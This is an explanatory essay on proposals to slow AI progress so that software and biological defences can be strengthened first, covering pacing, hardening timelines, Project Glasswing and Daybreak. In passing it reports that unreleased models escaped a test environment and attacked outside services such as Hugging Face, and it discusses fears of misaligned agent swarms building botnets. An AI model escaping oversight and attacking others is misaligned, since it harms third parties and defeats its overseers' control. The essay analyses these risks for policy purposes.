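# Slowing AI progress so that biosecurity and cyber defences can be strengthened first

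## What it means to slow AI so that defences can catch up

Proposals to slow AI for the sake of defence rest on the concern that AI models may gain the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological attacks faster than software makers, hospitals and health agencies can protect themselves. Slower AI progress would give those defenders time to catch up. The first clear case was in software. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in program code. A month later Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the work of securing software was no longer limited by finding flaws, but by people's capacity to check, report and repair them. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard of its own scans of open-source software, which is code that anyone may read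 and reuse. By 2 November, 5,087 flaws had been reported to the programs' maintainers, and the company knew of fixes for 629.

Other organisations besides Anthropic are also finding software flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, put the number publicly disclosed in 2026 at more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Many of these flaws had been in the code for years, and each repair makes it safer, so a high count is not bad in itself. The danger is in the period before a flaw is repaired, when attackers could find it.

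In biology, the same mismatch is feared but has not yet been observed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes in a 2026 report that current models outscore human virologists on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It warns that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning that nobody could develop or deploy a defence, such as a countermeasure to an engineered virus, in time to meet the new risk. Faster AI progress would leave even less time. IFP also concedes that these risks are hard to evaluate with the available evidence.

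Slowing AI so that defences can catch up is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without necessarily stopping them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and added that progress would still seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. Responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated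 AI research. A company that crossed one would be given incentives to move computing power and staff towards applying existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

Proposals to slow AI differ in how they would use the extra time. Amodei would use it mostly for work inside AI companies, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as better operations, alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside them) and longer testing. Lifland's argument is also based on alignment. Other people would have to repair hospital networks or build vaccine capacity, and a delay long enough for one kind of work may be too short for the other.

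### The shortfall

Hardening means making a system or a society harder to attack, or quicker to detect an attack and recover from it. Hardening time, H, is the calendar time from the decision to build a defence until that defence covers enough of what it is meant to protect. Whether H is too long depends on two durations on the AI side.

Warning time, F, runs from a credible forecast of a dangerous capability to its first appearance in any model. Some forecasts come from uplift trials, which measure how much more likely people are to complete a harmful task with a model than with only the other tools they have. The adaptation buffer, B, runs from that first appearance until the capability is widely available. A buffer exists because the leading models are expensive to build and their developers usually keep them private for a while. It ends because any given level of performance becomes cheaper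 to match. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). A leak can end the buffer sooner. Meta's Llama model was on the open internet one week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request.

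The policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She measures it from an earlier point, the clear forecast, so her buffer equals F + B. Separating F from B makes it easier to see what a policy changes, because slower development lengthens F, while tighter control over release lengthens B.

A defence arrives in time if H is no greater than F + B. Otherwise the gap is

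shortfall = H − (F + B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of hospitals needs 36 months (H) to replace its weakest computer systems. Forecasters predict the relevant attack capability 6 months (F) before any model has it, and the hospitals start work that day. Anyone can download a model with the capability 8 months (B) after the first model has it. The shortfall is H − (F + B) = 36 − (6 + 8) = 22 months, during which attackers everywhere have the capability and the hospitals lack the full defence.

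The shortfall can be larger than the formula suggests for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that work begins as soon as the forecast is made. If the hospitals spend five months arguing over the budget, the shortfall grows to 27 months. Second, it assumes that attackers must wait for the capability to spread. If a thief steals the leading model as soon as it exists, the buffer gives defenders no extra time, and the gap in the example is H − F, or 30 months. The same is true if the attacker is the model itself. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

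### Three ways to close it

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI along a chain. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm follows, and wider effects follow from that. Governments and companies can intervene before each link. Seen against the calendar, their options come down to three levers:

- delay the capability's first appearance, which lengthens F;
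- delay its spread, for example by releasing a model in stages or only through the developer's own servers, which lengthens B;
- shorten the hardening, which reduces H.

Arithmetically, any combination of these measures that adds up to the shortfall will remove it. In the hospital example, six months of slower development, six more months of restricted release and a building programme cut from 36 months to 26 would together be enough, since 26 − (12 + 14) = 0. Toner also recommends better forecasting, which lengthens F by giving an earlier warning, without delaying anyone's research.

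In practice, changing one term can change the others. Defenders now use the same models they worry about, so delaying the next model may also delay a tool that would have shortened H. Restrictions have a similar drawback. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a developer removing virology knowledge from a model, which may hinder a would-be attacker but also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. Extra months also help only if hardening continues during them. If the hospitals wait until the end of a six-month slowdown to begin, they gain nothing from it.

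### From a flaw to an installed patch

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is the change that removes it. A researcher or a model first notices something suspicious, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts only as a "candidate". Someone must then reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and report it privately to the maintainers, who in open-source projects are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The flaw is then "patched upstream", but users remain exposed until companies that build the component into their own products issue updates and administrators or individual owners install them. By long-standing custom, the finder withholds the details for 90 days after discovery, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes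 out within those 90 days, so that users can update before attackers learn of the flaw.

AI has sped up the start of this sequence far more than the rest, and it can add work to the later steps. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Administrators also cannot simply skip their own tests to save time. Hendrix and Faler point to outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others in a single week of November as a sign that hurried patches were breaking systems, though the link has not been established.

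Anthropic recommends safer default network settings, a second proof of identity at login, and full logs that help staff notice an intruder. These measures protect a system whether or not a particular patch arrives in time.

### Layers of biological defence

Biological defence has no equivalent of a software patch that every user can copy, so it relies on layers, each of which stops part of what the others let through. The first is prevention, which includes DNA synthesis screening, where firms that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer for signs of danger. If prevention fails, detection is meant to reveal an outbreak early, through reports from clinics or through metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can show a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Protection keeps people from catching the disease while they wait for a cure. It includes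 stocks of masks and other equipment, and cleaner indoor air, perhaps one day with far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne germs and that researchers are still studying for use in occupied rooms. Treatment relies on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests). Toner's list of biological measures includes something from each layer, although she describes it as a sketch by a non-expert.

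Several layers of defence can reduce harm substantially even when each is imperfect. In an invented example where screening stops half of all attempts and early detection halves the harm from the rest, expected harm falls to a quarter. This assumes the two fail independently. An attacker skilled enough to get past screening may also be harder to detect, in which case expected harm would be higher. The timing of one layer can also depend on another, because developers cannot begin a vaccine tailored to an unknown pathogen until someone has found it.

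### How much defence is enough

A country becomes "hardened" gradually, not on a particular date. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept rising, because of seatbelts, airbags, awareness campaigns and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. Each of these reduced deaths without eliminating them. Software security is similarly incomplete. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a newspaper editorial from November 2026, cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using the year before.

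An estimate of how long it takes to strengthen defences means little without a stated target. Protecting half of a country's hospitals takes less time than protecting nine in ten, and the last tenth may take longest. The time also varies by defence. An administrator can change a network's default settings without waiting for anyone else, whereas a vaccine plant needs construction, trained staff and regulators' approval. A one-year slowdown could be ample time to change the settings but make little difference to the plant.

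The right target depends in turn on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend at given levels of effort on each side. Where attacks are cheap, partial coverage helps little, because attackers move on to whatever remains exposed. The balance is hard to judge. The Times Leader editorial says defenders have at least a temporary advantage, and cites a Google finding that attackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of 2026. This low rate is somewhat reassuring, but it is what one would expect whether defenders had a lasting advantage or the buffer had not run out yet.

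People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would slow the growth of capabilities until the defences are ready, because they think H is too long for anything else to close the gap. Others, including Toner, would accept a short delay before each dangerous capability becomes widely available and use that time to prepare, giving vetted defenders the new models first. A third group would let development continue, put capable tools in as many hands as possible and concentrate on reducing H. The Times Leader editorial comes close to this third position, though it too would limit the strongest cyber tools to vetted defenders.

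## The case for slowing capability growth until defences are ready

The argument for a slowdown rests on three premises. Some AI capabilities help attackers sooner than they help defenders. Defences against those capabilities take a long time to build, because they need equipment, trained staff, budgets and often new laws. And AI models now do part of the research that produces better models, which could make the dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. If all three are true, defences will not be ready in time unless someone limits how fast capabilities grow.

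### The evidence for the premises

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an influential paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI benefits attackers first in biology and critical infrastructure, and helps them more than defenders even if both get the same tools at the same time. Developing and distributing a cure is much harder than making a harmful virus. Operators of power and water systems often cannot install patches promptly, because the equipment has to run without interruption or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The paper recommends keeping dangerous capabilities and advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, together with a form of deterrence between great powers, but does not call for slowing AI as a whole. The attackers' advantage is therefore an argument for restricting access at least as much as for slowing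 research.

IFP also holds that biology favours the attacker, partly because physical production limits defenders more than attackers. But it acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, the measured help AI gave novices was not significant. That result may be out of date, since models have improved on every biology benchmark since then, but in biology the premise still depends on extrapolation. The evidence in software is more direct, but it applies to defence as well as attack, since a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the maintainer.

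The least disputed premise is that defences are slow to build. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) states that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and cannot be improvised in a crisis. Legislation adds further delay. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei noted that Congress can take several years to act, and judged that governments' first responses to the new models were already at least a year behind.

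It is less clear whether AI progress is speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's own measurements do put its Mythos models on a steeper trend. But IFP points out that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August, and it thinks even fully automated research might only keep the present trend going. The case for a slowdown would still hold without acceleration, because the present trend is already fast. IFP estimates that the cyber capabilities of AI double roughly every five months, and few hospitals or water companies can replace much equipment in that time.

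### What Amodei would use the time for

Amodei's second reason for slowing down was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a personal worry and gave no calculation to support it.

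He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. The models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. He also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI. Apart from that debate,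 the work he describes falls to AI companies and their evaluators. He lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, but he defines pacing as companies taking long enough to "align and safeguard their models" and outsiders confirming it. Making Anthropic's models safer does little to protect a hospital from an attacker who uses another developer's model.

The first part of Anthropic's June framework would require the largest developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and give independent evaluators access. The second part covers what Anthropic calls societal resilience. For biology, it recommends mandatory DNA synthesis screening, surveillance that can detect unknown pathogens, and stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers. For software, it would fund government agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reported flaws, each within seven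 days. It also proposes a reserve of control hardware for power and water operators, since replacements can take a long time to arrive.

Anthropic does not make either part conditional on the other. Under the framework, a government agency could restrict a model if its developer skipped the required tests, or if an evaluator found that it posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. An evaluator might count weak public defences when judging that risk, but the framework does not require this, nor does it require developers to hold a model back until respirators have been stockpiled. Neither Amodei's plan for slowing down nor Anthropic's plan for hardening society specifies how much hardening should be complete before the slowdown ends.

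### The employees' letter and conditional pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls the ability to slow down "capability restraint". He treats it as one of three things that safe development requires, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk.

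IFP examined the letter in August and found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous and that an option to pace is a good response rest more on qualitative argument. The letter gives no specific justification for any of the three claims. IFP still thought preparation worthwhile, partly because an unprepared government might respond to a disaster with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

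IFP proposes the conditional pacing described earlier, which takes effect only if a company crosses a set threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would draw up the guidelines in advance, including a plan for moving researchers and computing power without ruining the companies commercially. IFP does not claim that anyone has crossed such a threshold yet. The scheme is attractive because people who disagree about the odds of an explosion of capabilities can still agree on the threshold. Those who think an explosion unlikely give up little, since they don't expect the threshold to be crossed.

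Under this version of pacing, some of the resources a slowdown frees could go to outside defences. IFP also says that better resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary. It argues, for example, that the US government would not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos if important computer systems had been highly secure and defenders had been able to patch new flaws rapidly.

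A simple model shows how this works. Let A be the harm that a capability would allow if nobody defended against it, s the share of that harm that gets past the defences, and L the most harm a society will tolerate. The actual harm is A × s, so pacing becomes necessary when A reaches

threshold = L / s.

If better defences cut s from 40% to 20%, the threshold doubles. If A doubles every five months, that gains defenders five months. If a slowdown stretches the doubling time to ten months, the same improvement gains them ten. A slowdown therefore makes defensive work more valuable, which may be the best argument for combining the two. Relying on defence alone would be demanding in this model, because defenders would have to halve s every time A doubled, and each halving is likely to be harder than the last. The five months are only illustrative, since real harm may not grow in proportion to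 capability.

### Proposals from the end of 2026

The debate became more specific on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, with an outline for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He suggested no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency such as CAISI would choose. He also proposed that for the first 60 to 90 days, companies should not use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day version of this restriction as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems, but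 these were in its own systems.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, provided Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Because research continues in the meantime, the six-week training delay would gain only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, but they are small compared with the years that the defences need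 according to Anthropic's framework. The longest of these delays would remove less than a quarter of the 22-month shortfall in the earlier hospital example.

Several critics concluded that slowing is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near a precipice. He says Amodei has offered to slow from 90 km/h to 85, whereas Häggström himself would stop the car. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in November that the world should pause progress in frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready, the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano's conditions for ending the pause also concern the AI companies. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent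 AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

None of these late-2026 proposals makes the pace of AI depend on how well hospitals, water companies or vaccine makers have prepared, although that idea follows naturally from the premises.

### The cost of delay

Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei takes this drawback seriously, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of Amodei's September essay, covered how far an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures.

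Advocates of slowing down reply that existing models would remain available. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models could already transform science and medicine, and that people have barely begun to use them. IFP's scheme would also direct resources towards such uses. In medicine, a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei. A few months' delay in frontier AI may therefore matter less to patients than speeding up that process would.

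This reply works well for a short slowdown, but less well for one long enough to build vaccine plants. Over several years, the models it delayed might have produced drugs that today's models cannot, and might also have helped to build the defences faster.

### Rivals who do not slow down

A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026. But in 2025 the company had written into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Countries face the same problem. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, expressed support after Amodei's September essay,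 but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

The replies differ depending on how long a slowdown each writer wants. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and would protect that lead with tighter export controls on chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, which he says is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China will probably be necessary. Biological defences also take years, so anyone who wants to wait for them is in the same position as Lifland, whatever they think about alignment.

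A deal would need verification. IFP describes devices that would monitor a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work its chips are doing, and spot checks that would rerun a small sample of that work. None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are developing them. Without them, governments might have to shut down data centres or inspect them on a large scale, and IFP warns that "pacing" could then become a euphemism for pausing. A slowdown would also have to begin by securing AI companies against theft. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of someone stealing it.

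### A slowdown without an end

The remaining objection is that the offence-dominance premise also counts against the policy. If attack is inherently easier than defence, defences may never be ready, and a slowdown that lasts until they are would be permanent. In the simple model, this happens when s cannot fall below some minimum. If at least 5% of the harm always gets through, the threshold can never rise above 20 × L. Once A reaches that point, further spending on defence would not allow faster progress, and the temporary limit becomes permanent.

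Advocates can answer that A may level off too. An attacker with a better model still needs materials, skill with physical equipment and a way to avoid being caught, so each improvement in the model may add less danger than the last. If A levels off below 20 × L, defences can catch up without becoming perfect. Nobody knows whether it will, and the answer may differ between biology and software.

Another answer is to permanently deny almost everyone unrestricted access to models that can help design pandemic viruses, while letting AI advance in other ways. This is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended, and it avoids holding back cancer research because of a problem in virology. But general ability in biology may be hard to separate from the ability to do harm with it, and the approach relies on keeping such models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment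 Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and warns that governments that neglect resilience will end up with harsher and less effective restrictions.

The open-endedness would also be easier to accept if advocates said in advance what "ready" means. A target such as nine in ten hospitals replacing their weakest systems would give a slowdown a possible end, which a goal of making hospitals safe would not. Amodei's thresholds have no values yet, and there is no agreed way to measure the safety improvements that would let a company pass them. thezvi has asked him whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Casar and Sanders have in effect answered a version of that question for superintelligence, since their ban would be permanent however good the defences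 became.

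## The case for a short delay with early access for defenders

Helen Toner favours a short delay in the spread of dangerous AI models, to give society time to prepare. She agrees that AI may soon make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, that society cannot yet reliably stop them, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she objects to governments trying indefinitely to stop such models from spreading, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, because open-ended restrictions become harder to enforce every year.

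### Why containment fails over time

Training the most advanced model costs more each year, while matching any given level of performance costs less. Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy goal. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast the leaders are moving needs to watch only the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the power grid. That ability remains dangerous after better models appear, and more people can afford to reproduce it each year.

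If training costs fall tenfold every two years, as Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 would imply, developers could match a $100 million model for $1 million after four years and for $100,000 after six. A regulator who at first watched a handful of companies would later have to watch small firms and then individuals. If someone published an equivalent model for anyone to download, containment would end even sooner, because nobody else would have to pay for the training.

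Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. If technical progress kept reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. That has not happened, but in AI, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. So she thinks export controls on chips could limit how many countries or companies build the largest clusters but could not stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

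Many supporters of open AI conclude from this that nobody should try to restrict these models. Toner replies that the danger remains whether or not containment works, so society needs some other protection.

### Using the buffer

The adaptation buffer is useful because during it defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner would make it start earlier, through better forecasts of specific dangers, and end later, by having openly available models lag months or years behind private ones.

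In 2025 Toner judged that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens. Steven Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, gave a similar warning that May. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic training to obtain and use biological weapons. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, took the announcement as a sign that several other developers would have similar models within months. Anthropic had not shown that its model posed this danger, and Adler accepted that the company might be wrong, or that getting laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge. Toner's approach requires people to act on such uncertain warnings, because waiting for proof would use up the buffer.

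For software, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats and helping them change their security practices. Developers would build the best models into widely used defensive tools before attackers had anything comparable, and governments would plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this work does not involve AI.

Toner admits that the plan could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". The same engineers and officials would have to deal with all of the threats, so each defence would take longer when there was less time to build it. Even one threat might be too much, because someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or because infrastructure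 operators could prove extremely hard to reform. She also does not offer the plan as an answer to AI models that escape human control, since people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

This admission puts her closer to the advocates of a slowdown than her criticism of containment suggests. If a defence takes longer to build than the buffer lasts, the options are to slow AI further or to accept a period without that defence.

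### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organise the preparatory work. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It takes three forms. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or costlier to attempt. Defence makes an attempt less likely to cause initial damage. Remedy limits the consequences of that damage.

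One of their worked cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Such a group may fear retaliation less than a state would, so avoidance includes international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders before they strike. For defence, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and share warnings with one another. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Backup power helps whichever flaw the attackers exploit, so a hospital can install it without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

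The other worked cases concern elections and handing decisions over to AI, but the same steps apply to biology. Suppose someone wants AI's help to start an outbreak. DNA synthesis screening, which denies the person materials, and a credible threat of prosecution are both forms of avoidance. If the first infections count as the initial harm, cleaner indoor air and protective equipment are defences. Early detection, vaccines and treatments are remedies, since they limit how far the outbreak spreads. Remedies are more urgent here than in the infrastructure case, because an outbreak can keep growing while people prepare the response. That makes it especially valuable to stop the attempt or the first infections.

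To adapt, a society has to assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to become widespread. Bernardi and colleagues warn that good information does not guarantee action. Societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

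### Project Glasswing

The main trial of giving defenders early access has been in software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks as partners. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, and to test their systems with simulated attacks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In May, Anthropic explained that it had withheld the model from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

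In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that the new organisations included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* said ENISA's terms were still under negotiation. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best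 available tools.

It has since moved towards wider access. In August it added a newer model, Mythos 5, to its code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out the three tiers of the new programme:

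- **Defense Access** covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Businesses, universities, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within days.
- **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take weeks.
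- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks. It is for a small group of organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Anthropic compared the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 through 50 trials of multistage cyber operations. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point and the model completed four, while under Red Team Access they blocked none and the model completed 34. Someone with Defense Access can therefore investigate an attack but usually cannot rehearse one. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* notes that the trials were the company's own evaluation, not an independent audit.

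### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI started with a wider group. In April 2026, according to TestingCatalog, it was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the programme became part of Daybreak, which also includes a tool for finding and repairing flaws and a scheme for fixing open-source software. Members may use Daybreak only for authorised defensive work, and OpenAI's general usage policies still apply to them.

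In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said the aim was to equip trusted defenders everywhere before attackers could use AI at scale. Another reason was that many defenders had found that leading models often refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that OpenAI also gave access to companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare so that they could protect their customers.

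OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, which had shown hacking abilities in safety tests that the company classed as critical. In September it gave full use of the model's cyber capabilities only to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. It would not name them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model's safeguards were well calibrated.

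So far that extension is partial. OpenAI's help page, which also covers newer models, lists looser safeguards on Astra for Daybreak Red members. Blue members have the same safeguards as the public unless they work within an organisation approved for Red. Even Red members need separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

### Small organisations come last

Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, although hospitals and water utilities have fewer staff and older equipment. The best argument for this order is that fixing a flaw in Microsoft's software or in Linux protects everyone who installs the update. With only a few places available, it makes sense to begin where each repair reaches the most people. However, the update still has to be installed on the hospital's computers, and early access for Microsoft does not fix software that the hospital configured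 badly itself.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that companies and governments should move from managing access to AI models to promoting it. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't cure anyone. China's lockdowns held back Covid-19 for about two years, but many people died when the lockdowns ended because Chinese vaccines were less potent than Western ones and few vulnerable elderly people had taken them. Restricting access to AI models could likewise conceal how unprepared defenders are.

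Ee and Kraprayoon's proposal resembles Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines quickly. Officials would first decide whom to help, giving priority to essential services and to suppliers whose products many other organisations use. Developers, security firms and national laboratories would then turn AI models into tools that suit a hospital or a water plant. They would test the tools on a digital copy of its systems to avoid disrupting the real ones. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on such tools for hospitals. Finally, engineers would work inside organisations that could not install the tools alone. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this on its own, because small public services are a fragmented group of customers and training skilled staff can take years.

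Anthropic's October changes partly address the objection, since a regional hospital can now apply for Defense Access. But approval doesn't give the hospital staff to use the model. Volunteer maintainers are also short of time, and in May some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. In October the company launched an opt-in scanning service for maintainers, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026). Being able to opt in helps, but maintainers also need paid time to act on the reports.

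### Vetted access can leak

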